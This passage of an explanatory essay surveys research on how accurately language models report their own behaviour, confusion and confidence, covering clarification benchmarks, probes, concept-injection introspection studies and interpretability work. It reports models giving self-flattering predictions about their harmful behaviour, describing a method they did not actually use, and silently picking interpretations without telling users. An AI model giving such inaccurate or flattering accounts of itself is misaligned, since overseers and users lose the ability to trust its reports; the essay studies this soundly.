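Seeing the items made the models' reports more accurate, but asking about the model itself gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and very little knowledge of their own particular tendencies. Models did give more flattering answers about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when they had only a description of the situation. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller ones, although the study could not rule out a modest improvement.

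This tests models' knowledge of their own behaviour rather than their comprehension. A person can understand a request to lie and still be wrong about whether they would agree to it. The capability evaluation, in which models predicted how well they would do in different subjects, comes closest to testing comprehension. Their reports about themselves correlated with their results at 0.43 when they could see the questions, and their answers about AI agents in general correlated at 0.40.

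The lack of a clear advantage for self-reports shows little in this case, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so a model had almost nothing to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others. The forecasts that models made from just a description of the subject are more informative. Their correlation with the results was only 0.06, while other models' scores predicted the same results with a correlation of 0.83. The reports therefore captured hardly any of the available information about which subjects were hard. However, these forecasts were for whole subjects, which is different from verbal confidence in a particular answer.

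Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. This is discouraging for Perez and Long's proposal, which depends on accuracy carrying over.

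## Experiments on reports of confusion and requests for clarification

A model that predicts its own behaviour badly may still detect when it has trouble with a particular message. Researchers can test this with languages that are rare in a model's training data. If the model fails a question in Swahili but solves it in English, the wording probably caused the failure. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) found that failures to understand the question were, in most cases, the main reason why reasoning models do worse in some languages than in others.

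### Doubts that stay in the reasoning trace

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, gave four models the same 125 school maths problems in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Yoruba and Zulu. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, got 433 of the 1,250 wrong, and gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the four, got 142 wrong. Kang and Kim then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each wrong response reflected a critical misunderstanding of the question. It found such misunderstandings in 358 of Qwen3-4B's wrong responses (83%) and 59 of gpt-oss-120b's (42%).

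A second judge, gpt-oss-120b, checked the reasoning trace and the final response for explicit doubts about what the question meant, such as "does this mean X or Y?" It didn't count routine remarks like "let me understand the problem". Kang and Kim report that the doubts often appeared in the trace while the final response remained confident, so users who see only the final response would get no warning. The judge was also grading its own traces, but spotting an explicit doubt is a fairly simple task.

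In one of the problems, the Doubtfire sisters are driving home with 7 adopted kittens when their mother calls to say that the family's two cats have had kittens. Patchy has had three times as many as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12. The right total is

7 + (3 × 7) + 12 = 40

When gpt-oss-20b got this problem in Swahili, it took Patchy's litter to be three times the size of Trixie's and answered

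7 + (3 × 12) + 12 = 55

The trace includes doubts about whether one phrase means "to bring home" or "to drive home", and whether the words for the 7 kittens might refer to adult cats. But the parts of the trace that Kang and Kim print contain no doubts about the phrase the model misread, the one about three times the number. A reader of the trace would have been right to distrust the answer, but explaining the two queried phrases would not have corrected it.

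Kang and Kim conclude that models have internal signals of misunderstanding but lack a way to act on them. Their analysis doesn't fully support this, because they looked for doubts only in failures, which gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. As a hypothetical example, if doubts appeared in 70% of the traces where the model misread a Swahili question and in 60% of those where it read one correctly, the likelihood ratio would be under 1.2. Doubts would then be better evidence that a question was in Swahili than that the model had misread it. Running the same judge on the traces behind correct answers would supply the false alarm rate.

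### "Wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning models express doubt often, so some of these expressions may be false alarms. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) collected expressions of doubt from the traces of four model families. "Maybe", "wait" and "hmm" were among the most common, but "hmm" accounted for 19.5% of the expressions in one family and 2.0% in another. It seems unlikely that the kind of confusion that calls for "hmm" is ten times as common in one family as in the other, so part of the difference is probably stylistic.

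*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested whether words like "wait" mark real reconsideration. It located the point in each trace where the model had committed to its answer, then looked at the first three words of every sentence before and after that point. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after, and no marker became consistently more or less common in all three models tested. A reader therefore can't tell from "wait" alone whether the model has already committed to its answer.

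One reason is that "wait" has more than one use. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), the probability a model gives to its answer often jumps at some point in the trace. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new idea ("Wait, but in this case"), and afterwards it tends to introduce a check ("Wait, but let me double-check"). Neither use necessarily means that the model has misunderstood the question.

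Sometimes, however, hesitation does come before a better interpretation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a single trace on a problem with an unfamiliar operator, written "@". An early "Wait, actually, the problem says" moved the model closer to the correct reading of the operator. After a later "wait", the model reopened a step it had already confirmed, and about 700 tokens of fruitless work followed. One trace can't show how common either outcome is.

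There is also some evidence that the words are connected to what the model does next. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found internal features that make "wait" more or less likely. Altering these features also changed the reasoning, for example by making the model start again from the beginning or double-check. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that putting uncertainty into words helps a model gain information and correct itself. Its list of such phrases came from cases where a model had corrected itself, so the list doesn't show how often the same phrases appear without a correction. "Wait" may well help a model reason even if it is a poor sign that the model has misunderstood anything.

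### Asking the model whether it understood

An observer could skip the hesitation words and simply ask. Kang and Kim tried this as one way of deciding which questions to translate into English. They sampled four answers to each question in its original language and four with an English translation supplied. A question needed translation if the share of correct answers rose by at least half, for example from one in four to three in four. They then compared five ways of predicting which questions these were:

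- Self-assessment: the model solves the problem and then states whether it understood the question. The prompt tells it to judge its understanding of the question, not the correctness of its answer. If it says no, it tries again with a translation.
- Tool use: the model can call a translator whenever it finds a question hard to interpret.
- A probe: a small classifier reads the model's internal activity at the end of the reasoning trace.
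- Fine-tuning: the model trains on examples that use a translation only where one is needed.
- LUAR, Kang and Kim's own method: the model also gets rewards for calling the translator at the right times.

They scored each method by macro-F1. For questions that need translation, F1 combines the method's hits, misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The same formula gives a second F1 for questions that don't need translation, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This stops a method from scoring well just because most questions are easy. If 20 of 100 questions need translation and a machine always reports that it understood, its F1 is 0 for those 20 and 160/180, or 89%, for the other 80. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 44%.

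| Way of deciding | Macro-F1, Qwen3-4B | Macro-F1, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 50% | 49% |
| Tool use | 54% | 46% |
| Probe | 67% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | 64% |
| LUAR | 78% | 70% |

Self-assessment did little better than the machine that always claims to understand, and it did especially badly in Yoruba. On the easiest problems in that language, Qwen3-4B got 9% right without translations and 78% when it had translations of them all. With self-assessment, the model would get a translation of any problem it reported not understanding. If it had reported trouble with even half of the Yoruba problems, its score should have risen to about 40%, but it scored 5%. The model must have claimed to understand nearly all of them, including the many that it got wrong because of the language.

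Qwen3-8B did much the same in Zulu, where self-assessment raised its score only from 16% to 17%. But when it could call a translator, it scored 78%. Perhaps it could act on a difficulty that it didn't report. The timing may also matter, since the self-assessment came after the model had answered. Or it may simply have called the translator for many questions that didn't need it. Its scores in English and Arabic fell, and its macro-F1 for tool use was no better than for self-assessment.

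The probe did better partly because it was trained on questions labelled with whether translation had helped, while the model got no feedback on its self-assessments. Whether translation helped is also close to, but not the same as, whether the model misunderstood. And Kang and Kim made new labels for each trained model, so the task differs slightly between rows of the table. Even so, a gap of 17 to 20 points suggests that the model's internal activity held information about its difficulties that was missing from its "yes".

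### Training a model to say when it needs help

LUAR gives a model the sort of feedback that the self-assessments lacked. Kang and Kim first trained the model on sample traces. Those that call the translator begin with the statement that "some parts are difficult for me to fully understand". In the second stage, a correct answer earned 1 point without a translation, 1.1 with a translation the question needed, and 0.9 with one it didn't need. A wrong answer earned nothing. The researchers wrote the report of confusion themselves, and training determined when the model used it.

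How often the model called the translator depended on the exact reward. When the reward counted only correct answers, the model soon called it much more often. A flat penalty of 0.1 for each successful call should in theory have left only the useful calls, but it suppressed calls throughout training. With the full reward scheme, Qwen3-4B translated about 20% of questions and raised its average accuracy from 45% to 54%, compared with 55% when every question was translated.

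Unlike the study of doubts in traces, this one allows an estimate of both rates. The trained model called the translator for 72.1% of the questions that the original model had consistently solved only in translation, and for 8.3% of those it had consistently solved without one. The likelihood ratio is

72.1 / 8.3 = 8.7

so the scripted sentence became a good symptom of trouble, at least in clear-cut cases like these. Much of this comes from telling languages apart, however. Among Yoruba questions the rates were 61.3% and 22.8%, a ratio of 2.7, and among Zulu questions they were 94.3% and 59.0%, a ratio of 1.6. An observer who already knows that a question is in Zulu learns fairly little from the report.

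### How often models ask for clarification

*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests models on incomplete tasks, counts only explicit requests to the user for something the task needs, because users can't answer a doubt that appears only in the model's reasoning trace. It doesn't count private reasoning, rhetorical questions or expressions of uncertainty without a request.

Models ask for clarification much less often than they should. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave five models factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with the thing it referred to removed. The models asked for clarification or refused to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and 1.7% of the complete ones. Most of the 1.7% were multiple-choice questions that had lost their options, so most of these responses were justified too. The models were about 20 times as likely to respond this way when a question was incomplete,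 which makes a request or refusal strong evidence that something is missing.

The absence of a request for clarification is much weaker evidence that the question was complete, because the models answered two thirds of the incomplete questions. They were less accurate when they did so. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete version in 20.

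In other tests, models asked for clarification far less often. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B asked about only 1.6% of the queries in one set of vague queries and 2.0% in another. Two people judged that at least 96% of a sample from the first set and 100% of a sample from the second called for a question. But they saw the complete version of each query next to the vague one, so they knew what was missing. A person who saw only the vague query might have guessed more often instead of asking.

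A model may not request clarification because it hasn't detected the ambiguity or because it has learned to answer regardless. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations with 1,000 questions, including "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they gave the models the same questions to answer, even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

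Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing, and suggest, plausibly, that training rewards models for answers that look helpful. "Knowing" may be too strong, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Without background passages, some were wrong about more than half of the clear questions. A model that called 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones ambiguous would barely be distinguishing between them. The prompt also told the models to answer, and a person given the same instructions might well pick the most famous Annie. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

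Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily lead models to ask more clarifying questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models ambiguous requirements for computer programs and found that nearly all of them asked fewer questions than the task needed. Reasoning made their code correct more often but did not increase the number of questions they asked. The paper attributes this to models first committing to an interpretation and then using the extra reasoning to work within it.

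### Needless questions

Getting a model to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask only when it should. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave models data-science tasks under two sets of instructions. When the instructions encouraged questions, the models asked often about ambiguous tasks, but also about fully specified ones. Many of the needless questions were about style or about information already in the prompt or the data. When the instructions discouraged questions, the needless ones mostly disappeared, but the models often chose an interpretation of the ambiguous tasks without telling the user. Changing the instructions can therefore change the value of a question as evidence, even when the model is the same.

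Training can improve on this. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Both were the best results among the methods compared. *CLEAT* also found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ a lot in accuracy, so a high rate of asking does not by itself show that a model asks at the right times.

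Users may trust an assistant too much because it asks clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people read responses that contained a faulty paragraph. They agreed with that paragraph 66% of the time if the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions, and 57% if it hadn't. They also reported the fault less often (30% against 38%). With 180 responses in each group, these differences are modest. They fit the idea that people take a question as a sign that the assistant has understood them, and then check its answer less carefully.

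### What a well-aimed question adds

"I'm confused" reports only that something is wrong, whereas a good clarification request also identifies what is missing. Suppose a maths problem leaves out one of ten quantities. One machine detects that the problem is incomplete but asks about a quantity at random, so it is right 10% of the time. Another works out how the quantities depend on each other and is right 90% of the time. Both machines would print "I'm confused" equally often, so that report can't be used to tell them apart. But the second machine is nine times as likely to ask about the missing quantity, so a correct question is evidence that a machine has worked out how the quantities are related.

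*QuestBench* (2025), one of several benchmarks for asking clarifying questions, tests whether models can pick the question that would supply the missing information in a reasoning problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, picked the right question for 98% and 91% of the problems in two sets of school maths, but for only 50% in logic and 42% in planning. Its choices were therefore good evidence that it had worked out how the maths problems fitted together, but much weaker evidence that it had done so for the planning problems.

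In *MIRA-Math* (2026), a program generates each problem and records which facts it has withheld. The tested model asks for what it needs in its own words, and a second model with the withheld facts determines whether to supply one. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a simulated user who reveals only what the model explicitly asks for, so saying only "I'm confused" would get the model no information. The paper also found that training with rewards for covering the missing points improved both the questions and the final answers.

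A model can correctly report that something is unclear and still misidentify what is unclear, as in the kitten problem. Su and Cardie found a milder version of this in questions that models had correctly called ambiguous. Compared with people, the models too often attributed the ambiguity to several things sharing a name and too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a battlefield. A report of confusion alone would not have shown these differences.

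SHRDLU's reply about the pyramid fits this argument well. But its question about "on top of" was just as apt, and a user couldn't have told that Winograd had supplied both meanings. One apt question is therefore limited evidence of comprehension if somebody could have prepared it.

Language models are trained on text containing many apt questions, so they may produce one without comprehension. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm planning a trip, what should I pack?" Asking where the user is going would be sensible, but a rule triggered by the word "trip" could produce the same question. An observer can check by adding the destination to the message, after which the model should no longer ask. The paired questions in *Wrong with Confidence* apply this check on a large scale, and the models mostly passed it when they asked at all.

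Even that check doesn't show whether a model's question depends on its own difficulty or only on what people usually find unclear. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) examined this with tasks in which a model must work out which item a description refers to. The researchers first measured how confident and accurate each model was when it had to choose, then let it ask for clarification instead. The models tended to ask about items on which they had been less confident, and some asked more about items they had found difficult. Qwen-7B asked less than 0.1% of the time, too rarely to compare. These results suggest that the requests depend partly on the model's own uncertainty, but the difference in confidence was small.

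How a model uses the reply to its question is further evidence of whether it understands. If a model asks where the user is going, is told "Norway in January" and recommends sandals, it has asked the right question without understanding why it mattered. *Clarification Is Not Enough* trained two small language models to handle incomplete questions over several turns, and found that answering correctly after the clarification remained the bottleneck.

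## Comparing what a model says with what happens inside it

When a language model outputs "Which pyramid do you mean?", it may have failed to identify one pyramid, or it may be repeating what people usually ask after such a message. Researchers could find out why SHRDLU produced a question like this by reading its program. Nobody wrote a language model's rules by hand, so researchers have to measure its internal activity to find out whether a report depends on the state it describes.

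### Probes and interventions

A language model represents words as lists of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Researchers record these numbers while the model answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe also works on new questions, the numbers contain information about whether the model's answers are right.

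A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it, because a probe can pick up a by-product. For example, a car's bonnet stays warm after a drive, so anyone who touches it can tell that the car was driven recently, but nothing in the car depends on the bonnet being warm.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They found activity that represented Texas, suppressed it, and turned on activity that represented California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", the information about Texas would have been present but apparently unused.

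Researchers could test "I'm confused" the same way. They would look for activity inside the model that differs between messages it interprets correctly and messages it misreads, then alter that activity while keeping the message the same. If the report appeared and disappeared with the activity, the report would depend on something close to misunderstanding. A model could fail this test because it contains no information about its misreadings, or because it contains that information but doesn't use it in its reports.

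### Stated confidence and internal signals

The most direct comparisons between models' reports and their internal activity involve the confidence that models state in their answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It was right 57.2% of the time but gave a near-maximum rating 97.7% of the time.

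To measure how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, pick one of each at random. The score is the probability that the right answer has the higher rating, counting a tie as half:

score = P(right answer rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A score of 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.554. Probes on the same questions scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on which layer and which word's activity they read.

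A score near 0.5 doesn't mean that every rating is worthless. Suppose a model only ever states 95% or 50%, and states 50% for 2% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Its score is

(0.98 × 0.10) + ½ × (0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10) = 0.54

which is close to chance because nearly all the pairs are ties. But a rating of 50% is five times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so the rare low rating is a useful warning.

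Cacioli also states that probes reach 0.6 to 0.8 on items where small models' stated confidence is near chance, citing his earlier study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026). That study reports no probe results, so the support for this range comes from his measurements on Gemma 3 4B. The earlier study does show that the problem with stated confidence occurs in several models. Seven small models answered 524 trivia questions, and their confidence ratings scored between 0.527 and 0.683. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95% or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50%.

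Other researchers have found stated confidence more informative. Cacioli cites a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences can be better calibrated than the probabilities the models assign to their answers. Calibration differs from what Cacioli's score measures. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A model that is right 57% of the time and always states 57% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

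A 2026 study by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues conflicts more directly with the idea that stated confidence is uninformative. As Cacioli describes it, the larger Gemma 3 27B gives ratings that vary by degrees. The model computes its confidence while answering, stores it next to the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The stored information also explains differences in the ratings that word probabilities don't. Cacioli tested models with 3 to 9 billion weights and used a very short prompt, so his results may not hold for larger models or more careful questions.

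Training can also make the ratings more informative. Cacioli had Gemma answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence that matched the share of its answers that were right. His planned version left out the questions that Gemma usually got wrong, so almost every training example had a high confidence target, and the score fell to 0.509. When he put those questions back, the score rose to 0.774, while training on the same ratings in shuffled order left it at 0.501. The trained model nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%, which gives a rating of 95% a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 for a right answer. But the model answered only 49.7% of questions correctly, fewer than before training, and Cacioli hadn't planned this version in advance, so the result needs repeating.

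These experiments fit the multilingual maths results, in which a probe was better than the model's self-assessment at predicting when the model needed a translation. However, confidence in an answer differs from comprehension of the question, since someone can understand a trivia question perfectly and not know the answer.

### "I can't answer" and familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines factual questions. By default, some of its internal activity promotes a reply that it can't answer. Other activity, which responds to familiar names, suppresses this default. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name suppresses the default and the model answers "basketball". If the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers turned on the activity associated with a known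 answer, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

"I can't answer" therefore depends on a state inside the model and is not just a phrase that often follows questions. ELIZA's "I am not sure I understand you fully" was also a default, which appeared when the program found no keyword. Unlike ELIZA's, the model's default depends on something relevant, since a model is less likely to have information about a person whose name it doesn't recognise.

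A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar name may have suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it didn't know the relevant fact. Glenberg and Epstein's physics students made a similar mistake when they judged their comprehension of a text by how familiar they were with its subject. The model's report that it doesn't know is a reasonable sign that a name is unfamiliar, but a less reliable sign of whether it knows a particular fact.

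It is also mainly a report about knowledge. A model that declines to name Batkin's sport has probably understood the question, because it has identified the name and what the user wants to know about it. If the same kind of mechanism produced "I don't understand", it might detect unfamiliar words but not the model's misreading of a familiar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these pathways in a simplified copy of the model, then checked the main ones by intervening in the original. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. The results show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often those mechanisms produce its reports.

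### A schoolbook explanation of addition

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum. Another works out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

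The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way the model added them. The model probably gives this explanation because its training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1 but none of the model's own pathways, which developed during training. This fits Zhang's view that models learn separately to describe a procedure and to carry it out.

This is good evidence against relying on a model's account of its own methods, but weak evidence that the model doesn't understand addition, because people can also reach an answer one way and justify it another. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks it often wants a justification, and the schoolbook method is a good one. In addition, the model in this example answered without writing out any steps. If a model writes out the carrying and uses each step to get the next, the same explanation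 could be accurate.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

In the addition example, researchers had to work out what the model was doing before they could check its report. Lindsey avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by creating the internal state himself. He recorded a model's activity when it read "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "constellations", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that represented constellations. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

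Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence runs inside the model. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it.

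The last condition excludes a model that starts a reply with "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" only because someone stimulated the activity that produces that word. Lindsey did not test this condition directly, but he asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and being pushed toward the word "constellations" doesn't by itself make a model answer "yes". He counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, identified the right concept, and reported the detection before naming the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses similar grading rules, under which a model fails if it denies detecting anything but adds that it is having its usual thoughts about the injected word.

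Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If the true false alarm rate were above 3%, a run of 100 trials with no false alarms would be unlikely, so the likelihood ratio of a correct detection is probably at least

0.20 / 0.03 = 6.7

A denial is much weaker evidence. If Lindsey injected a concept in half of the trials and every failure were a denial, the probability that a denial followed an injection would still be 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%. Some of the failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the concept had affected its words even though the model did not report it.

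An injection might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The injections did not increase "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed a detection just to be able to mention the concept, so another version of the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

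A model's ability to detect an injected concept depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. Training also matters. Models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance at detecting injections. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms.

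One experiment came closer to ordinary conversation because it didn't ask the model directly about its thoughts. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on both its earlier internal state and whether the word fitted the conversation.

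In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a model may detect a concept injected into its earlier context without reporting it. Qwen-32B normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, but its middle layers carried clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it correctly reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Without the document, the model's denials were almost worthless as evidence that nobody had injected anything.

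These results show that a model's report can depend on an internal state in the way that testimony requires, but they don't show that reports of confusion do. A concept that a researcher adds to a model's activity is unnatural, and detecting it may take only a simple mechanism for spotting activity that doesn't fit the context. Misreading a sentence may not produce anything so unusual, especially if the wrong interpretation makes sense.

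### Questions that change the state

Even a report that depends on an internal state may describe a state that the question produced. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes on eight models to measure the internal activity that goes with happy, interested, focused and impulsive answers. They then compared the probe readings with the models' self-ratings, from 0 to 9, during 800 conversations.

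Before the rating question, the probes were weak predictors of the ratings. Even in cases with a clear positive association, they explained only 2.0% of the variation. At the start of the model's answer, they explained 13.6% in such cases. The rating question shifted the probed state by about three standard deviations, but a question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much.

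Altering the activity that a probe measured changed the corresponding rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases. A rating of happiness, for example, might depend more on the activity for interest than on the activity for happiness.

Asking a model "Do you understand?" may prompt it to reread a message it had misread. Its "yes" may then be true only of the second reading. This would be harmless if the model also corrected its answer. To find out whether the original answer rested on a misreading, an observer would need a measurement taken before the question was asked.

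### Representations a model can put into words

Some information inside a model may affect its behaviour without being available for the model to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the information that a model can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later, and does this for each word in the model's vocabulary. It averages the effect over 1,000 texts to find patterns that make a word available in general and not just in one context. The researchers call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

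In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model's internal pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the answer became "Rugby".

To test whether the J-space matters more for reports than other activity, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside, adjusted to the same strength, did so in only 5%. A probe trained on all of a model's activity could therefore find a lot of information that the model can hardly report.

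Another experiment distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses for a given task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern for Spanish was active in every task, yet only the questions about the language depended on it. The model must have used other information about the language to continue the passage.

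After the swap, the model reported the language incorrectly but still used it correctly. An observer who relied on the report would have underestimated how well the model was handling the passage. The same gap between report and use could also lead a model to report that it understood a sentence when the activity guiding its behaviour reflected a misreading, though Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

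False reports may also have internal causes. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, although they had injected nothing. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", and the pattern for "elephant" had already been active while it was reading the question. When they injected the pattern for "lightning" at that point instead, the model reported lightning. A report of a thought can therefore reflect the model's actual activity, even when its claim that somebody inserted the thought is false.

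The researchers chose the J-space patterns for their effect on words, so some connection between the J-space and words was inevitable. The model's use of these patterns in silent reasoning was less predictable. For example, to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify a spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

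Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study of its models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Butlin and three co-authors find strong evidence that models can report some representations and use them flexibly. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace, and note that the lens covers only concepts that match one entry in the model's vocabulary. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal mechanisms of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on another model.

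The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest testing whether the J-space contains a model's confidence, its detection of errors, and the boundary between what it knows and doesn't know. This is close to what an observer would need to know to judge whether a model that says "I'm confused" is right. There are a few early signs of this. For example, the word "damn" becomes active after a model fails to suppress a thought as instructed, although that is different from failing to interpret a message.

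### Who did what to whom

Researchers can also study comprehension inside a model by comparing its activity with the brain activity of people who are reading, as James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki did in a 2026 study in *eLife*. According to Infobae, they scanned the brains of 30 people who read 108 sentences, and compared the scans with the internal representations of eight language models. Many of the sentences used almost the same words but changed who did what to whom, as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" do.

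All eight language models predicted brain activity better than a simple model that ignored word order, but clearly worse than a model that explicitly represented each participant's role in the sentence. The language models treated sentences with reversed roles as more alike than people did, both in people's own judgments and in their brain scans. Because the pattern appeared in all eight models, the researchers doubt that it reflects a weakness of one particular system.

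This is evidence that the models don't represent sentence meaning the way people do. It is weaker evidence that they fail to grasp who bit whom. According to Infobae, the researchers accept that models can identify grammatical structure when asked to. They claim that models don't combine this structure with the meanings of words as readily as the brain does.

A small part of a model's activity may also strongly affect what it reports. Gurnee and colleagues found that less than a tenth of a concept's representation had most of the influence on reports. If information about roles is similarly concentrated, two sentences could produce similar activity overall and still lead to different answers about who was bitten. To find out, researchers would have to alter the information about roles and ask the model who was bitten.

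A difference between a model's processing and the brain's would trouble someone who thinks that understanding requires processing like a human's, but Block did not think intelligence requires it.

### Whether inner mechanism is still only form

Searle would probably have replied that none of these measurements bears on whether a model understands. On his view, finding that a report depends on an inner state would show only that one formal state, a list of numbers, had caused another, as happens in any program. The man in the Chinese room could carry out the Spanish experiment himself. He would replace one row of figures with another, follow the same rules as before, and send out "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" without knowing what either word meant or that he had changed the language.

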